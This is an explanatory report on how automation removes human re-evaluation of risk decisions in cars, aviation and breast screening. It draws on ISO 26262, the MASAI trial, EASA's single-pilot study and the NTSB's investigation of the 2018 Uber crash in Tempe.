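# When humans stop re-evaluating automated risk decisions: safety and accountability in safety-critical AI

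## What does it mean to revisit a risk decision, and how does the step disappear?

Safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants, can harm people or the environment if they fail. Anyone who builds or runs one has to make risk decisions, which are judgements that a risk is acceptable or that it calls for a given action. For most of the history of these systems, people made these decisions and looked at them again. A driver who thinks a gap is wide enough glances at it again and brakes. An engineer who approved a brake design reopens the file when garages start reporting failures. Re-evaluation is this second look, by a person with the power to change the decision. That person is the human reviewer, who might be a safety driver in a test car, a second pilot, or an analyst who checks a satellite's planned manoeuvre.

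Driverless cars, drones and satellites now judge many risks and act on them with nobody in a position to re-evaluate the decision. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes this change as removing a layer of risk management that human intervention used to provide. Its example is a drone that steers itself clear of a collision, where a remote operator would once have done so. The paper takes this change as a premise and does not measure it. The description is also simplified, because people used to re-evaluate a risk at several points, and automation removes some of those reviews and turns others into a formality.

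### The steps of a risk process

Risk management follows much the same steps in ordinary workplaces and in automated driving. *Five steps to risk assessment*, a leaflet for employers from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists these steps: identify the hazards; decide who might be harmed and how; evaluate the risks and choose precautions; record the findings and act on them; review the assessment and update it if necessary. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar sequence for automated driving from the international standards. Engineers find the hazards, estimate the risk, compare it with the acceptable level and treat it, then continue monitoring and reviewing.

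A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, with an unclear shape in its lane 60 metres ahead. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a car that does not slow for something in its path. Estimating the risk means combining the probability of harm with its severity. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) associates a near-collision with the probability of a collision, and the collision itself with the severity of harm to people, which depends on whether the car runs into something ahead, collides head-on or is hit from behind. The driver estimates both probability and severity by eye. The shape may be a plastic bag or a child, and braking hard risks a collision with the car behind. She then judges that driving over a bag is acceptable but a small chance of hitting a child is not, and acts, for example by lifting off the accelerator.

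She then keeps looking, which is so ordinary that it hardly seems like a step. When the shape moves and she sees that it has legs, she goes from lifting off the accelerator to braking fully. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, and with firm braking (7 m/s², a fair assumption for a dry road) it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves roughly 46 metres, or 3.3 seconds, before braking comes too late. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she has about 1.8 seconds to change her mind.

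Engineers go through the same process at a desk, years before the car encounters the shape. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, they rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily a driver can avert the harm). Together the ratings give an integrity level, which determines the safety measures the design needs. These decisions also get a second look, as colleagues and outside assessors check the work and engineers keep a hazard log, which lists known hazards and how far each has been dealt with. Salem and colleagues treat this log as the basis for managing risk after the vehicle goes on sale.

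Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the chosen measures in place, and no set of measures reduces it to zero. An automatic emergency brake lowers the risk of hitting an object in the road, but it can fail to brake when needed, or brake when nothing is there and cause a rear-end collision. Salem and colleagues count the risk from both failures, and the total residual risk must be below the acceptable level before the vehicle can be called safe.

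Engineers defend this conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes how engineers break that overall claim into smaller ones, such as that the software tests are complete, and support each with a specific item of evidence, such as a test report. A regulator or independent assessor then reviews the whole case. The safety case therefore records people's risk decisions and the reasons for them, and without such a record it is hard to reopen any of those decisions.

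### On the road and over the years

A driver who goes from easing off the accelerator to braking fully re-evaluates risk during operation. Within seconds, she overrides what she or the machine had decided about one shape on one street. Engineers re-evaluate risk over the system's life, when they reopen an assessment because the design has changed or something has gone wrong. This takes weeks or months, and their correction can reach every car of that type, but often only after someone has been harmed.

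In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid says that people need time, knowledge and skill to override an automated system. They need enough time to understand what the system is going to do. They need to know its limits and its surroundings, preferably from a source other than the system itself, as a judge can check a computer's sentencing recommendation against case law. And they need practice in the action they may have to take. Without these, McDermid argues, people can still exercise control beforehand, by deciding whether to let the system operate at all. That decision is limited by what they knew when they made it, so the less people can override a system while it is operating, the more depends on someone revisiting the original assessment.

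Industry practice does not always provide for revisiting a risk decision. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that carmakers working to ISO 26262 presume a vehicle safe once it enters series production. If a defect turns up later, they attribute it to a faulty development or manufacturing process, and it may lead to a recall. By contrast, UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track safety performance indicators in the field and feed the results back into the design.

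### Four ways the step disappears

Human re-evaluation disappears most visibly when the system takes over the decision. In a driverless car, software classifies the shape, estimates the risk, picks a response and carries it out, while the passenger may not be facing forward. ISO 26262 offers no direct way to rate this. Its controllability scale, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable), concerns harm that people avoid "through the timely reactions of the driver", and a driverless car has no driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) notes this gap and proposes also rating whether the car can hand over to a backup function and reach a safe stop before the hazard causes harm.

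Their scheme shows what the driver used to contribute. It has four classes, from T0 (seamless backup) to T3 (none achievable), and engineers subtract the class they claimed at design time from the class the evidence supports in a particular scene. Suppose the design promises a reliable pull-over to the hard shoulder (T1), but a lorry is blocking the shoulder and the car can only stop in its lane (T2). The difference is one class. A driver heading for the shoulder would see the lorry and reconsider. Without a driver, the car has to handle the blocked shoulder unaided unless the engineers foresaw it. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. The scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds between the classes.

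Drivers also did work that no specification mentioned, such as making room for a fire engine. When a robotaxi cannot resolve a situation and stops in its lane, stopping may be defensible given its own collision risk, but it blocks the street for everyone else. Koopman and Widen report that by August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person, but they took up crews' time and attention.

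In other cases, the person can still intervene, but her work changes from deciding to monitoring. Ryan and colleagues model a simple arrangement in which software looks for pedestrians on a collision path and issues a warning, and a safety driver brakes if necessary. If she relies on the warning, her own check depends on the software detecting the pedestrian first. For example, if the warning comes when the pedestrian is 30 metres away instead of 60, she may have only 1.2 seconds left in which to start braking, and if she needs 1.5 seconds to react, she cannot stop in time. Monitoring also deteriorates through automation complacency, the reduced attention of a person who monitors a system that usually works, which played a part in the fatal collision of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the University of York post, skills also fade when people seldom use them, and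 a person whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" on whatever it proposes.

At the desk, the loss of re-evaluation is harder to notice. A driverless car can recalculate a risk many times a second while the human judgement that determines its response stays unchanged. That judgement may be a threshold in the software, such as the estimated collision probability above which the car brakes hard. The engineer who chose that figure made a risk decision about every street the car would ever use. Gleirscher expects developers to fill in risk tables at design time and the machine to reassess some of them continuously as it runs. This reassessment updates the estimate, but it does not by itself prompt a person to ask again whether the car should act at that level of risk.

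Such a figure becomes outdated when vehicles encounter cases that its author never considered. Koopman and Widen think this may keep happening on public roads for as long as the vehicles run, since much of the danger could come from a large number of hazards that are each very rare. For example, if the training data includes too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a road worker in yellow as a person.

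Revisiting a risk figure is even harder if nobody wrote down the reasoning behind it. Salem and colleagues write that engineers following ISO 26262 apply measures that experience has shown to be adequate, without stating a target level of risk. This worked while a driver could overrule the system, because the driver's own ability was the standard for acceptable risk. There is no agreed replacement for systems that drive themselves. A 2022 European Union regulation does require manufacturers of automated driving systems to define their acceptance criteria, so later reviewers at least have stated criteria to dispute.

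Finally, a review can go ahead on schedule without anyone examining anything. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* tells employers "Do not rely purely on paperwork", because the priority is to control the risk in practice. For the car at dusk, a paper review might be a yearly signature on a safety case whose test reports describe an earlier version of the software. Or the hazard log might still list the hazard as dealt with because nobody has asked whether the detector works in poor light. Koopman and Widen see a commercial reason for this, since companies that treat a standard as a compliance exercise have a strong incentive to read its definitions in the cheapest way, but they don't count how often such reviews happen. Shinde and colleagues would make an empty review harder to pass off as a real one by rejecting any fallback rating unless it states its operating conditions, definition of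 failure and sample size.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the shape was a person and the car hit her. Asking who was responsible then involves four questions, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates by drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | The safety driver has the job of watching the road and braking if the software does not |
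| Causal | Being a cause of the outcome | The software classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, so the car did not slow |
| Moral | Being the author of the outcome, or open to blame or praise for it | A manager knew that the detector failed at dusk and kept the cars running |
| Legal | Being liable to a legal sanction, such as compensation or punishment | The operating company has to pay the injured pedestrian |

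In an ordinary car, the driver often bore all four kinds of responsibility. She had the job of watching the road, failed to brake, deserved the blame and paid through an insurer. When reassessing the risk is no longer her job, the four can fall to different parties, or in some cases to nobody.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Darkness, the misclassification and an inattentive safety driver might together suffice for the collision. If the set no longer suffices without the misclassification, the misclassification was a cause. The driver's inattention is a cause by the same reasoning, and the test does not rank the two causes.

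Software can therefore be a cause and have tasks. Porter and colleagues assume, as they say most scholars do, that it cannot have moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats an AI system as a person and, in their view, such a system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. By contrast, the law recognises companies as persons, and most philosophers count them as moral agents.

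Role-responsibility can be badly assigned. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the capabilities and support available, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. They call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, and the driver with 1.2 seconds is expected to do nearly that.

Legal responsibility does not correspond exactly to the other senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a condition of liability, but Ryan and colleagues note that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for harm it did nothing to cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

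The moral sense is the least settled. In their later paper on evidence, Ryan and colleagues ask who is answerable, meaning who can fairly be asked to justify what they did, rather than who deserves blame or praise. They consider blame too condemnatory for a field that depends on people reporting their own mistakes, and too quick for one in which some risk always remains. On this view, a developer who did everything reasonable to reduce the risk may owe an explanation for the collision without deserving blame for it.

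## What does a risk process lose when people stop revisiting its decisions?

A person who re-evaluates risk decisions does several jobs, few of which appear in any specification. She catches some errors. She may know things that no sensor detects, and when the written rules produce an odd result, she may remember what the designers intended. She keeps the system from running in conditions its designers never planned for. When something nearly goes wrong, she can notice it and tell the people who could fix it. Software can do part of this work, so the loss from removing her is large in some systems and too small to measure in others.

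### A check that fails for different reasons

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can check the other. This works because their errors are partly independent. Both may be tired, but they are unlikely to misread the same figure at the same moment. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) give an example from a flight simulator in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the European aviation regulator, EASA. A medical emergency developed in the cabin while one pilot was alone at the controls and the other was away resting. The lone pilot picked the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake stood until the second pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together, using a standard method that runs from facts and options to a final check. This happened to one pilot in one scenario, so it illustrates how a second pilot can catch an error but does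 not show how often that happens.

A lone pilot can recheck the choice. Rutten and colleagues think this works for some tasks, but people who check their own work are prone to error, presumably because they make the same assumptions both times.

A second person can share those assumptions. Rutten and colleagues list a false position caused by GPS spoofing (counterfeit satellite signals) among the failures that pilots find hardest to detect. No alarm sounds, and the position looks plausible. A second pilot who reads the same display gets the same wrong position, and can catch the error only by comparing it with something else, such as a radio beacon or the coastline below.

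### Information the system cannot sense

A reviewer with her own source of information can catch errors that even a careful check of the system's data would miss. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses AI Clinician, an experimental system that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, powerful drugs that tighten the blood vessels. There is some evidence that large volumes of fluid increase mortality. AI Clinician uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends a dose of each treatment for a four-hour window.

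Patients lose some fluid that nobody can record electronically, such as through the skin and breath, so AI Clinician may misjudge how much fluid a patient is carrying. Burton and colleagues warn that it might recommend more fluid when a clinician could tell that the patient is already "waterlogged", though they do not report a case of this. A clinician combines the patient's history, a physical examination and the recorded numbers, while AI Clinician has only the current numbers. However, it can respond to subtler changes in those numbers than a doctor and a bedside nurse would pick up.

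Testing did not remove this weakness. Trying the system's advice on real patients could have harmed them, so its developers estimated how well the advice would have worked by comparing it with decisions clinicians had already made. Their method treated all patients in the same recorded state as equivalent, so it could not distinguish a patient with too much fluid from a dehydrated one if their recorded numbers matched. A reviewer who reads the same record at a desk can do little better, because the information needed to tell these patients apart is at the bedside.

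### What the designers meant and what they wrote down

Even with complete data, a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still do the wrong thing. Burton and colleagues use "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour people intend, which is often implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build from. They trace it to three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe fully, a system that is itself hard to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

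In the sepsis example, doctors intend to cure the patient, while AI Clinician chooses actions that will probably move the patient towards states with a higher score. These two aims usually coincide, but someone has to notice when they don't.

Drivers routinely deal with the semantic gap and rarely think about it. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and a solid line runs down the middle of the road. The law forbids crossing the line, but most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go around. A car that follows the rule strictly stops, and a driver behind who doesn't expect this may hit it. A human driver considers what the rule is for, but if there is no driver, engineers have to do this in advance for every rule and every street.

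Engineers can write some of this flexibility into the software, but it then becomes a policy that every car follows. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), as many human drivers do. The programmed behavior broke traffic law and counted as a safety defect, and the manufacturer had to recall the system.

Machine learning lets engineers supply examples of good driving instead of writing rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because the engineers must now show that the behaviour the system has learned matches what they intended. They imagine software that rates part of a video frame 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26 percent chance of being human and a 67 percent chance of being a road sign.

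For now, developers mostly narrow the semantic gap by restricting the system to simpler conditions, such as motorways in good weather or a few mapped districts. This works only if something keeps the system within those limits.

### Operating limits and near misses

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. Koopman and Widen point out that older safety practice often relied on the operator's judgement to stay within those conditions, as when a pilot decides not to fly in extreme weather. The pilot is re-evaluating the original safety case, because engineers judged the aircraft safe under certain conditions and the pilot checks whether those conditions hold today. A driverless car has to make this check itself. It should not start a trip outside its limits, and it needs a safe response if fog comes down during the trip. This may be hard,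 because the fog that puts the car outside its limits also degrades the cameras it would use to detect the fog.

People are unreliable at enforcing limits too. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation into a driver-assistance system that drivers were supposed to supervise. Cars using it had collided with emergency vehicles in at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed a pattern across the crashes rather than a single reproducible fault. The system did little to keep itself within its operating limits or to make sure that drivers watched the road.

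That recall came only after a pattern of crashes. The American road safety regulator generally looks for a defect it can associate with a pattern of losses. A near miss involves no loss, so it becomes part of a pattern only if somebody notices it. A driver who brakes at the last moment for a pedestrian at dusk knows she nearly hit someone. If she is a test driver, she writes a report, and engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt.

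Now suppose a driverless car takes the same pedestrian for a plastic bag and misses her by half a metre. Its log records a plastic bag and no near miss. Engineers can search logs for hard braking or small gaps between the car and people, but both searches depend on the software having recognised the person. Burton and colleagues expect developers to keep amending specifications as they learn how their systems behave in real use. Developers learn less if the errors that matter most don't appear in the log. It is uncertain how much designers ever learned from ordinary motorists, since most probably tell nobody about a near miss. The loss is clearer for test drivers and pilots, whose job includes reporting what they notice.

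### When a second look does harm

None of this proves that a human reviewer makes a system safer overall, because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose an automated system makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 10,000 wrong, which is 10 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them leaves two. If she also wrongly overrides one good decision in 10,000, she adds about 10 new errors, for a total of about 12. If each of her errors does as much harm as one of the system's, her review has made the system less safe.

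| Per 100,000 decisions | System errors left | Harmful overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer catches 80% and makes no wrong overrides | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She also wrongly overrides 1 good decision in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| As above, but only a tenth of wrong overrides do harm | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The break-even point follows from comparing the harm she prevents with the harm she adds. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, *f* the share of good decisions that she wrongly overrides, and *h* the average harm of a wrong override, as a fraction of the harm of an uncorrected error. Per decision, she prevents *e* × *c* of harm and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*. As *e* is tiny, 1 − *e* is practically 1, and review reduces harm only if

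*f* × *h* < *e* × *c*

With the numbers above, if every wrong override does harm (*h* = 1), the reviewer has to keep wrong overrides below 8 in 100,000, or one in 12,500. If only a tenth of them do harm, the limit rises to one in 1,250. How often she can be wrong therefore depends on what her overrides can do. A reviewer who can only slow a car gently may be worth having even if she is often wrong, but one who can swerve it into the next lane has to be right nearly every time.

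The condition also gets stricter as the automation improves. If the system errs once in 100,000 decisions instead of once in 10,000, break-even drops to one wrong override in 125,000. A reviewer who made a poor system safer can therefore make a good one more dangerous, even if she performs as well as before. This is a serious argument for removing people from some decisions, but the calculation includes only the errors she catches and the ones she adds, not anything she does to enforce operating limits or report near misses.

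The reviewer's catch rate is easy to overestimate because it depends only on the cases that the system gets wrong, and these may be the cases that would mislead her as well. Suppose half of the system's errors come from faulty information that she shares, like the spoofed position or the incomplete patient record, and she catches none of those. If she still catches 80 percent of the rest, her overall catch rate is 40 percent. Six errors in 100,000 then remain instead of two, and she breaks even at one wrong override in 25,000. Automation complacency can lower the catch rate further. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that giving a reviewer her own source of information could help as much as telling her to concentrate.

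### Breast screening with fewer second readers

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the removal of a human check. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but in this trial Swedish researchers replaced most of the second readings with software. They randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to one of two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read those with lower scores. Only 7.2 percent scored 10, and the software failed to score a few, so a single radiologist read about 92 percent of the scans in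 this group.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software's marks on suspicious spots in the higher-risk scans stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. Their readings were only partly independent by design, because the researchers wanted them to know when cancer was more likely. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk group, roughly the top one percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9 percent of the group.

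Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI, mostly one reader | No AI, two readers |
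|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more, but it does not establish a decrease. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer cases, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

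Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval after screening. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that a later round of screening would have found, and finding them early could well help. Some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which is evidence against widespread overdiagnosis, but they do not rule out some overdiagnosis.

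The break-even condition helps explain why a programme can tolerate so many false alarms. Even with AI, radiologists recalled more than two healthy women for every cancer they found. A needless recall leads to further examination, which is unpleasant and worrying but much less harmful than an untreated tumour, so *h* is small. If a needless recall did as much harm as a missed cancer, the programme would do more harm than good.

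MASAI cannot show what the second radiologist contributed, because the researchers removed most second readings and gave the remaining radiologist new information at the same time, and no group had a single radiologist without AI. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers two other prospective studies that help separate these effects. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did about as well. Even when AI read alone, two radiologists met to discuss the scans it had flagged, so people still decided whom to recall.

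Software therefore seems able to replace a second reader of mammograms without a measurable loss of safety, at least when the radiologists are experienced. The MASAI trial used 16 experienced radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a Swedish programme that recalls unusually few women. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on the risk score.

### One pilot at the controls

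Aircraft manufacturers have proposed something similar for long flights. One pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, with extra automation to compensate. The study for EASA examined whether this would be as safe as keeping both pilots in the cockpit. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments in which a pilot was alone for up to two and a half hours.

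Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. They found no technology or procedure that makes up for the lost cross-checks. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision a pilot might face. In the experiments, almost all participants raised concerns about the missing checks.

The second pilot also checks on the first pilot's condition. In an earlier simulation that the report cites, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A pilot can notice odd inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask how the other person feels. None of the monitoring devices the researchers considered could match this. Tiredness may be a more common danger than incapacitation. In one experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several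 pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

A companion report on single-pilot flying, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989 that give some idea of the stakes. Pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed the aircraft safely every time. Charter and airline flights also differ in their aircraft and crews, so the second pilot may not fully explain the airlines' better record.

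A sleeping pilot can be woken, but grogginess can then impair their judgement for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot has perhaps 15 seconds to wake, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to the proposal. Crews who had just cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had been together throughout. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of their planned support systems, so the study could not assess them. EASA therefore limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. It wants evidence that new monitoring and workload-reducing technology helps on flights with two pilots before anyone considers flying with fewer.

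### Why the two studies point in different directions

In Sweden, the researchers had a substitute ready and could measure how well it worked. Transpara analyzes the same image as the radiologist by a different method, so the two are likely to make different mistakes. Nearly everything relevant is in the image, although 15 percent of recalls in the AI group were due to symptoms that women reported, which the software could not detect. The semantic gap is also narrow, since the software only has to assess whether a scan looks like cancer, and a biopsy can later show whether a suspicion was right. By contrast, a pilot choosing where to land with a sick passenger has to weigh weather, fuel, runways and hospitals, and nobody has yet built a system that can check that whole decision.

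Losing the remaining person also has different consequences in radiology and aviation. If a radiologist is ill, a colleague can read the scans the next day, and two radiologists can meet to discuss a difficult case. A flight cannot be paused, so if the lone pilot were incapacitated, the aircraft would have nobody to make decisions or check the automation while the only replacement was asleep. The Swedish protocol also kept two readers for the scans where a mistake was most likely to matter. Airlines would find that hard to copy because they rarely have a risk score before an emergency in the cruise.

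Part of the disagreement is about proof. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women, and any rise in interval cancers below 20 percent would have been acceptable. EASA requires at least the present level of safety, but serious failures in aviation are so rare that a trial could hardly detect a change. Rutten and colleagues put medical incapacitation in flight at 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, so a trial would need about 22 million hours to expect a single case. Simulators can measure fatigue and wrong decisions, which are far more common, but only with many more crews than have taken part so far. Rutten and colleagues also give no figure for how often a second pilot turns a good decision into a bad one, so their study cannot show which side of the break-even point the cockpit is on.

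## How did unrevisited risk decisions contribute to collisions and crashes?

Serious failures are usually too rare to show up in a trial, so much of the evidence about them comes from accident investigations. Investigators work back from a crash to decisions that people made months or years earlier. They have done this in detail for an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged one, and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. But human review can also make things worse, as it did in one incident covered by more recent inquiries into Waymo's robotaxis.

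### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

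| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
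| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The small drop in speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

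The software tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but did not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB attributed this partly to how the software reclassified objects. Each time it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which in this case showed that she was walking across the road. It then assumed that an unknown object was stationary, or that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The software also was not designed to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only after steadily tracking someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

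People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of a block. Test operators regularly encountered them, and operator training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. The company therefore had the information it needed to revisit its assumption about pedestrians, but it used that information to train operators and left the software unchanged.

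Uber had also made a risk decision about braking, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when this second began. If it could still avoid the collision afterwards, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

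The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because Uber also limited the car's braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. By the same calculation, if the car had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking force build up four times as fast. With that setting, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

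The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, though a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Uber had fixed both technical problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority.

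Each of these decisions left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. In the autumn of 2017, Uber weakened that protection by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. One person had watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. A new tablet made logging simpler, and Uber could run more cars with one operator in each. The NTSB points out that the second person had also helped watch the road, and that the second person's presence had reminded the driver to do her job.

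The staffing change was a good reason to reconsider the decisions about braking, since both depended on an alert operator. But no one at Uber was assigned solely to notice such connections. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

Uber also had evidence that its operators were not always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had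 put her phone. On an earlier lap along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

The operator looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in clear view in the next lane, and the car could have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB attributes the long distraction to automation complacency and says that Uber had not done enough to counter this well-known risk.

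The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The board listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Herzberg's blood tests showed methamphetamine, which the NTSB thinks may have impaired her judgement.

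Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between the operator and the company. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the charging decision to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019), which quotes this finding, notes that she gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence too weak or saw no suitable offence.

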